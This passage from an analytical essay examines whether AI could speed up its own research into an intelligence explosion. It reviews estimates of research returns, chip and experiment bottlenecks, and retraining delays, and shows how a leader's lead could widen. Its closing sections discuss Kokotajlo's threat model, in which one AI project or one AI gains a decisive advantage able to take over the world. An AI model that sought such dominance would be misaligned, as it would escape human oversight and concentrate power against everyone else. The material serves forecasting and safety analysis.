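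Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't use papers. They estimate that at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field improved about threefold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending, this method puts r just under 1.

They then correct for the fact that AI researchers in a software explosion would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. The simplest version of this correction cuts r to a third and puts all their central estimates below 1, too low for software alone to sustain an explosion.

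Eth and Davidson expect a stronger loop. Using evidence from several areas of computing, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1 in their model. They think the first AI that can fully automate AI research could lead to dramatically better AI within months, even on the same chips. They accept that a shortage of chips and long training runs would slow this, but think researchers could plausibly work around both.

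In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The three years include the progress that normally comes from more and better chips, so this is somewhat faster than the example from Chan and colleagues, in which the last 13 months contain about three years of software progress.

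In the forum version of their paper, Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate a really large explosion. A millionfold improvement in software might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person into 30 million superintelligent AIs that think 120 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

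Of the estimates that lead to an explosion, almost all have it lasting between a few months and several years. Bostrom would call most of these moderate takeoffs. For a takeoff to last only hours, progress would have to start at a pace enormously higher than today's, or the equation would have to hold far beyond the point where its authors trust it.

### What AI companies report about their own research

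All this concerns AI that can do all of AI research. Current AI can't, but it already does a lot. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development work that AI completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

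OpenAI says nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, including the teams that train, test and secure future models. It also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These numbers show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going. A researcher who no longer writes code may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects widely differing figures for the effect on productivity. At Anthropic, engineers' daily output of approved lines of code grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview thought AI made them about four times as productive.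 In a broader survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic, which reported the largest gains, also sells the product, and even METR's survey relies on people judging their own productivity.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase is hard to interpret because the company gave no starting level. A rise from 0.01% of research computing power to 1% would be 100-fold. The increase is evidence that OpenAI finds AI coding very useful, but it also means that research effort has been growing faster than older estimates assumed. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the returns to that effort are lower.

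AI is also uneven at research. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to try next with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6, from September 2026, fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. An automated research system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

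In 2023 the best AI could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, and now it can complete some that take hours or days. Chan and colleagues say that if recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call these extrapolations tentative. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of their co-authors, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

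### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

The nine economists and researchers who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* ask whether AI progress would now keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In the main version of their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows
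- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many tests. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

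One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI did not raise engineers' productivity at the start but had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff believed. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

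Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining at present.

This is consistent with the 17-month example. Their condition becomes r > 1 if research effort rises in proportion to software quality, which is what Chan and colleagues assume about full automation. Under that assumption, doubling software quality also doubles research effort, whereas at 9% per point it raises research effort by a little less than 50%. So r could be above 1 while the loop is still too weak, because people and older tools still do much of the work.

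The conclusion also depends on the return to research being about 1. If the true figure were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, and the fourfold gain were real, the loop would already be just above the threshold. The two estimates define research effort differently, so combining them gives only weak evidence. But if the more optimistic figures are right, the margin is too small to be reassuring.

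Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, a shortfall that large would mean that AI had made research only about 30% to 65% more productive since February 2025. That is far below what Anthropic's staff believe, but it overlaps with the lower end of METR's survey. Whether the loop is nearly strong enough or far too weak therefore depends largely on how much AI actually speeds up research, which people are bad at judging from their own experience.

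Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, finds the case clear but says it rests on many assumptions, and he remains agnostic.

The loop seems to be getting stronger, which is the other objection to relying on today's numbers. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points of the index and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

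Chan and colleagues accept that the loop is below the threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the people who wrote the economics paper call their calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the first one's use to almost nothing but can't improve the second. The whole system becomes only about twice as efficient, and then the burst ends. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI can test some improvements much more easily than others.

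Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might speed up its own research without improving as quickly at everything else. A computer can check code and mathematics quickly, so AI can practise and improve at them without much outside help. Many other skills depend on slow or messy feedback from the world. An AI could therefore make very fast progress at finding better algorithms for a while, and still be little better than before at running a business or a military campaign. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though an advance such as AI that learns from far fewer examples could quickly broaden it.

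## What would slow the loop, and who would take part in a slower one

Even an acceleration confined to AI research needs chips for experiments, time to train new models, and people for any task the AI can't do. Any of these could slow the loop. A slower loop would give competitors more time and might also bring in new ones. If better software can't sustain the acceleration alone, the leader will need more chips, which other companies and countries make.

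### Experiments and scarce chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than they could try. The correction that cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to a third accounts for this possible bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks it among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

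How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends on how well thinking can replace computing. Researchers short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, or try ideas on small models first. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much of the other is added.

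Suppose a company relies equally on chips and researchers, and it gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. In the standard formula, if σ is 0.5, its effective research effort almost doubles, and even infinitely many researchers would only double it. If σ is 2.58, its effective research effort rises about 330-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If companies switch readily to the cheaper input, computing power and labor are probably good substitutes, and this version of the model puts σ at 2.58.

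Their second version counts experiments close in size to the best current models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. As the best models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but wages made up a shrinking share of spending. This suggests that the companies couldn't easily replace experiments with people. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

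If researchers and chips are substitutes, software alone can sustain an explosion whenever r is above 1. If they are complements, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle which version is right. They lacked figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant for a decade, and they warn that it could make the second version's estimate badly wrong. The first version uses better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if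 that version were correct.

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling on the speed-up might be high. A commenter on the forum version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of a typical AI company employee. Bob could use the same formula to argue that even billions of superintelligences would speed up his field only by a limited amount, but he would be badly mistaken, because his world has far too little labour for its chips. The formula gives a low ceiling only if chips and researchers are roughly in balance now. The commenter thinks this would be an astonishing coincidence, since computing power has grown much faster than staff.

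AI might also learn to predict a large model's behavior from smaller and smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant. If it kept improving, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments.

### Tasks that still need people

Good software won't speed up research much if a few necessary tasks can still be done only by people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large collection of tasks in which doing one very well doesn't fully make up for doing another slowly. With the paper's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half of them would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold.

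The ceiling therefore rises steeply as AI learns the remaining tasks. But the company also needs its AI to get more research out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. Otherwise the company would only be spreading the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates separate returns for the two kinds of progress, and both have to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli measures the range of tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that had still required people, and he attributes a little under half of the growth to software. These estimates give returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

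The returns for efficiency are only 1.07. By his pooled estimate, the computing power needed for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

Because these figures are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Only efficiency was too low in 37%, and only the range of tasks was too narrow in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that hard-to-automate tasks would probably slow the loop less than slow gains in efficiency would.

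I would be too generous to AI, however, to treat a longer time horizon as progress on every kind of research task.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the horizon could become infinite while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, because METR's tasks don't test for either. If AI research depends on these abilities, the figure of 3.45 is too high. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it can't rule out a bottleneck there.

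### How long each turn takes

A company that finds a better training method may have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from it. Forethought's rough 2025 research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. As software becomes more efficient, a company can use some of the gain to train an equally good model in less time, so the delay shrinks as the acceleration continues.

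The slowdown could still be large. If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. A rival six months behind would start its own explosion after a three-month one had ended, but with four months left in a ten-month one.

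Ord studies the same delay more generally. In the growth equation behind the 17-month example, AI improves continuously, and every gain immediately helps produce the next. He replaces this with separate turns of the loop, each of which takes a certain amount of time, called the generation time, and improves the AI by a finite amount.

His proof that this usually prevents infinite growth is short. If only finitely many turns have finished by a certain date, and each has added a finite amount, the AI's ability on that date is finite. Ability can therefore reach infinity by a fixed date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) only if infinitely many turns finish before then, which requires their lengths to add up to a finite total.

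If turns of the loop take one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. But the time per turn can fall towards zero too slowly for that. If turns take one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, the first 83 take about five months, and more than 12,000 fit into the next five. The total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many turns have finished, however much each one improves the AI.

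Many kinds of growth are faster than exponential but have no asymptote. If an AI improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it is about 310 times as good after a year. Its growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite. Ord argues that this is the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth when generation time can't shrink to zero.

Growth of this kind can still be extremely fast. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1, and each turn adds the square of its current ability. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in five turns, or 15 months if each turn takes three months. Ord himself stresses that even a steady tenfold speedup, with no acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

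It matters more for rivals that generation time probably has a minimum. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model underneath stays the same. Better initial training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If reaching superintelligence took twenty turns of the loop, each at least a week long, it would take at least twenty weeks, whatever the value of r. A takeoff of a few hours would need either very few turns or turns that take minutes.

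### Whether fast growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast long enough to produce AI far beyond human ability. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt: new ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, physical resources run out, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

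His evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from several fields. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. AIs that replaced human researchers would also find the easy discoveries already made.

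Thorstad also gives an example of growth that looked explosive and then slowed. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. In the United Nations projection he cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad finds the opposing arguments too thin. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve quickly by reading a huge library. Thorstad agrees that this would help, but sees no reason to expect it to lead to superintelligence, since humanity already has the library.

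Some of these doubts are weaker against the newer estimates of r, which already account for ideas becoming harder to find. But those estimates are too uncertain to satisfy someone who wants extraordinary evidence.

The argument about computing power depends on how one measures ability. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But Ord points out that the standard chess rating, Elo, is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right model for measuring intelligence.

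Thorstad's strongest point is that nobody can infer many orders of magnitude of growth from a short trend. This is a strong objection to predictions of godlike AI, but a weaker one to predictions of a temporary explosion. If growth were extremely fast for a year and then levelled off, a company a year behind would still have missed all of it.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) uses a simulation to test how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Agents search for useful hypotheses, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best one available. The superintelligent agent does this 90% of the time and the ordinary agent 10%. Otherwise they choose at random.

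When every available hypothesis concerned something real, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one, taking 12 steps to the ordinary agent's 20 or so. With three useless hypotheses added for each real one, it finished 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent slowed to about 100 steps while the superintelligent one took 13. High intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is large and noisy, and such a search may involve many slow tests.

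The speedup can't exceed nine in this comparison, because 90% is nine times 10%. That limit comes from how Luuk defines intelligence, so it doesn't show how much better than people an AI could be. The simulation also leaves out competition and how researchers build new ideas from earlier results. The results on testing time are more informative. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 95 times as long to finish. Required approvals had a similar effect, cutting the superintelligent agent's advantage in one digital setting from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

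Luuk accepts that tests can be very quick when the work is purely digital. Most AI research is purely digital, so his argument against a software explosion is fairly weak. It applies much better to chipmaking, where engineers have to build things and see whether they work.

### Three kinds of explosion

If the software loop is too weak, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it also does the research and design work of chip companies and their suppliers. In the third, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

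Forethought expects AI to automate AI research first, then chip engineering, then factories. AI companies can watch their own researchers at work and collect the data to train a replacement. Such data is harder to collect on chip engineers, who work elsewhere and pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Automating factories also requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

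Each loop would probably continue after the next one began, so there are three kinds of explosion. The table shows Forethought's estimates for each. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Explosion | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates (rough judgement) | Room for growth in effective compute (rough judgement) |
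|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models: months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip design | The above, plus fitting new technology into factories (months) and printing new chips (many months) | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| The whole chain, including factories | All of the above, plus building new chip factories: years | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

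The chances apply once AI has automated all the relevant work, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call the companion analysis, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note in which they have less confidence than usual.

The chances rise down the table because the added loops look stronger. For software, Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In hardware, each doubling of research inputs has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, though some of those inputs were equipment rather than thinking. In factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate, as long as raw materials don't become too hard to extract.

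The estimates of how much room for improvement remains are even more speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts would take about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning. Closing that gap would provide five of software's 12 orders of magnitude, and the other seven are a guess at how far software could surpass the human brain. Chips might add six more as they approached a physical limit on energy efficiency, and more factories might add five using energy available on Earth.

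The explosion most likely to happen eventually is also the slowest to get going. It might begin at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and take years to become dramatic. It could still become extremely fast, because new technology would shorten the delays.

### Who owns the inputs

Each kind of explosion would depend on different people. A software explosion needs only existing chips and good algorithms to run on them, so whoever owns those chips and algorithms would control it. Most of the world's AI chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States, so Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen there. If it went far enough, one country or even one company could end up with most of the power.

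An explosion that also needed better chips would give some power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have important parts of the chip industry. The AI companies would still run the AI, but they couldn't keep up the pace without these suppliers. An explosion that needed many more factories would involve mining, construction and energy production too. Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states would then be more likely to play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly and face fewer regulations.

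A supplier's power to slow the loop depends on how soon the leading company needs new chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines at the start of a ten-month software explosion, the company would still have the chips it had installed. The embargo would reduce how many it could buy later, perhaps after the explosion was over. If progress depended on a new generation of chips every year, the same embargo would delay each generation.

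Suppliers also don't need powerful AI of their own to have influence. A country that makes an essential machine can demand something in return, such as access to the leader's AI, but only until the leader can manage without the machine. Superhuman engineers might find another way to make chips, although they would still have to build and test the equipment. So a slower explosion would involve more parties, but some might have only temporary influence.

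A full industrial explosion would not always spread power widely. A country with leading AI, its own chip industry and plenty of energy would depend less on others than the United States does now. Forethought's prediction that power would be broadly distributed assumes that different parts of the supply chain stay under separate control.

### A burst that stalls

The timing of the three explosions could vary. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to drive the acceleration, which has to wait for factories. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips, so the later explosions follow without a noticeable pause. In that case, chip-making countries might have little time to use their influence.

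The "bumpy" scenario falls between these. Software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down. Further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. At the recent rate of roughly tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute is about three years of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 40% chance of a burst that fits between three and ten years of progress into one year, but this estimate doesn't cover whether progress would stall afterwards.

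If the leader's progress stalled, competitors could catch up quickly. Suppose the leader's software improves a thousandfold over six months at a steady exponential rate, and then doubles only every six months. A rival follows the same path four months behind. When the leader slows down, the rival's software has improved only tenfold, so the leader is 100 times ahead. Four months later, the rival's software has also improved a thousandfold, and the leader is only about 1.6 times ahead.

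Those four months would be the leader's best chance to do something decisive. If the leader did nothing, or had to build new factories before it could act, it would soon face a rival with similar software.

How far the rival caught up would depend on why the leader had stalled. If both faced the same limit, such as too few chips for experiments, they would probably stall at similar levels. But Ord notes that an explosion might also stop because of limitations in the AI that started it. In that case, a rival with a different design might stall earlier or overtake the leader. After that, both would need more chips, and whichever had the better supply could pull ahead even if its software was slightly worse.

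## How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

While the leader's progress is speeding up, followers who stay the same number of months behind fall further behind in capability. They can catch up if the leader stalls.

### Three months on a steep curve

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The follower has today what the leader had three months ago, so the capability gap between them is however much the leader has improved since then.

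If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6, times as good as the follower's. This ratio stays the same as long as growth stays steady.

Accelerating growth changes this. Chan and colleagues don't calculate the gap between two companies, but it follows from their 17-month example, in which λ − β is 0.39. With software quality set to 1 at the moment of full automation, the solution to their growth equation is

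A(t) = (T / (T − t))^(1/0.39)

Here t is the number of months since full automation, and T is about 19 months, when the curve reaches its vertical asymptote. The follower's software at time t is as good as the leader's was three months earlier, or A(t − 3). Dividing A(t) by A(t − 3) gives the gap:

gap = (1 + lag / time left)^(1/0.39)

The "time left" is T − t, the number of months until the asymptote.

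| Months since the leader's full automation | Months left | Leader's pace (start = 1) | Leader's software | Follower's software | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 7 | 2.7 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 6.3 | 114 | 19 | 5.9 |
| 17.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 367 | 32 | 11 |
| 18.5 | 0.5 | 38 | 11,200 | 77 | 150 |

(The first gap is slightly below 1.6 because growth on this curve was a little slower before month 0.)

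By the last row, the follower's software is 77 times as good as the leader's was at the start, and is improving more than five times as fast. But the leader's software is now about 150 times as good as the follower's, even though the follower's lag in months hasn't grown.

The formula depends on the lag as a fraction of the time left, so small differences in lag matter more as the explosion goes on. Once the leader's pace has increased tenfold, its software is three times as good as that of a follower one month behind, and about 39 times as good as that of a follower six months behind. At the start, the same lags would have made it about 1.1 and 2 times as good.

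The same thing happens in a bicycle race, as Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) points out. When the leader of the Tour de France starts downhill, a rider thirty seconds behind drops further back in metres, even if both pedal equally hard. The essay, from a grant-making organisation, is about poor countries rather than rival AI companies. It notes that Britain's income per person rose from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today, because the Industrial Revolution reached Mali much later.

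In the central scenario for AI, growth in rich countries rises to about 18% a year, and poor countries automate their work ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by about five, which is roughly the size of that gap.

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a wider gap between the leading AI and one a few months behind makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows as its owner reinvests the money its AI earns.

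### What a gap of 150 would mean

In this model, a gap of 150 means that the leader has the equivalent of 150 times as many AI researchers, not that its AI is 150 times as intelligent.

Some large ratios also correspond to small practical differences. Ord gives the example of reliability, which engineers often measure by the average time between failures. Suppose the leader's AI makes a mistake once every 1,000 hours of work and the follower's makes one every 100 hours. The leader is ten times ahead on this measure, but on one-hour tasks the two AIs succeed about 99.9% and 99% of the time. The follower might barely notice its disadvantage when writing routine software, but it would probably be crippling in an operation with thousands of steps that all have to go right.

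### Where the curve ends

The real curve can't reach the asymptote, so the gap can't keep growing as the formula predicts. How the acceleration ends also matters.

Progress might stop accelerating but stay fast. Ord thinks this is plausible because each round of self-improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time. He describes an explosion that starts with steady growth at a human pace, speeds up as AI takes over the research, continues for a while as steady growth at a machine pace, and then levels off.

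Suppose the steady machine pace were ten times the original, so that software doubled about every two weeks. The gap between leader and follower would widen during the acceleration and then settle at about 100. The table shows a gap of only 11 at the same pace because there the leader had just reached that speed. So a lead can be very large without growth accelerating, as long as growth is fast enough.

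When progress levels off, the follower catches up. Suppose software can't get more than 10,000 times better than it was at full automation, and both companies follow the curve until they hit this limit. The leader reaches it after about 18.5 months, when it is roughly 130 times ahead. Its lead falls to 56 times a month later and 15 times a month after that. The follower closes the gap when it reaches the limit at 21.5 months. In total, the leader is at least ten times ahead for a little under four months. A real limit would probably slow progress gradually, which would make the peak gap smaller.

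All of this assumes that the lag stays at three months. It will stay constant only if each company's acceleration comes from its own work and the follower neither learns from the leader nor loses access to anything the leader had. Kokotajlo's attempt to argue from a constant lag depends heavily on this assumption.

### Thirty years in the age of steam

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's prediction of a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

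He began by claiming that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were soon obsolete too. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer side could keep shooting down the older planes until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined.

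A 30-year lead might have been enough to dominate the world, but nobody had one. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between 3.6 months and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could well have one.

The historical analogy is suggestive but weaker than it appears. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign fuel and materials, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough to keep German tanks and aircraft running for long. Kokotajlo's examples also compare whole countries, with their armies and factories, whereas an AI company three months ahead of its competitors doesn't have a three-month lead in military or industrial power. A small organisation would presumably need a longer lead than a great power to dominate the world, because it would start with much less. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian,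 and the figure of 30 years is his own judgement.

### A hoard of ideas

Kokotajlo answered the objection that no single project could out-invent the rest of the world with a toy model in which a project can gain a lead in capability without doing so.

In the model, projects discover ideas and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use every published idea as well as its own hoarded ones. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and the second project has hoarded 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the second project 1,050, even though the leader discovered only a small part of the total. The leader also adds to its hoard slightly faster, so its lead grows. If having more ideas makes a project better at finding new ones, the lead grows faster still.

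For this to happen, the leader has to keep its secrets and do without the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo argued that neither problem would become 10 to 100 times harder just because technology was moving 10 to 100 times faster. Spies would still need time to infiltrate an organisation. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. Investors would still tolerate losses for a few years, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

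Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in the transition, with huge private investment or unlimited government money. They would keep using public research while hiding their own. The leader might begin a year ahead, and leaks and sales might cut this to six months midway through. He compared such a lead to one of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, however, half a year is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. This leader would therefore have enough of an advantage, by his 30-year standard, only towards the fast end of his range.

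### Two cars and the wind

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he says none of his critics had caught. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he recommended leaving the original essay out of an annual collection.

A project's lead can be measured in ideas or in clock time. If one project has hoarded 100 ideas and another has hoarded 10, the first is 90 ideas ahead. Its lead in clock time, which is also the follower's lag, is how long the second project will take before it can use as many ideas as the first can now. If every project finds ideas ten times as fast, a lead of 90 ideas takes a tenth as long to close.

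Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with two identical cars on the ramp to a motorway. The second car enters three seconds after the first and accelerates in the same way. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If both end up at 30 metres a second, they will be 90 metres apart. This corresponds to the case where every project hoards all its ideas, as in the table of software quality.

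Now suppose most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, just as published ideas speed up every project at once. At first the cars are moving at 5 metres a second, one 10 metres ahead of the other, so the second is two seconds behind. If the wind brings both up to 50 metres a second, they are still 10 metres apart, but the second car is only a fifth of a second behind.

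In Kokotajlo's example, the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries and the other 10% from its own work. Its lead grows slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in time. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

Suppose progress at the two AI companies that started three months apart again becomes ten times as fast, but this time entirely because of ideas that both can use. The ideas the leader has kept to itself still make its software about 1.6 times as good as the follower's, but an improvement of that size now takes about nine days instead of three months.

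| At ten times the original pace | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each company accelerates through its own work | 3 months | About 11 |
| Shared ideas accelerate both | About 9 days | About 1.6 |

### Whether the shorter lead could still be enough

By Kokotajlo's own rule, a project also needs less of a lead when progress is faster, so a lead of nine days might still be useful. In the replies to his review, a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might. He thought the best confirmation would be historical data showing that the lead needed for domination had shrunk in proportion as discovery sped up, but he didn't have such data.

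Suppose his rule is right, and a project starts with a one-year lead when thirty years would be needed to dominate.

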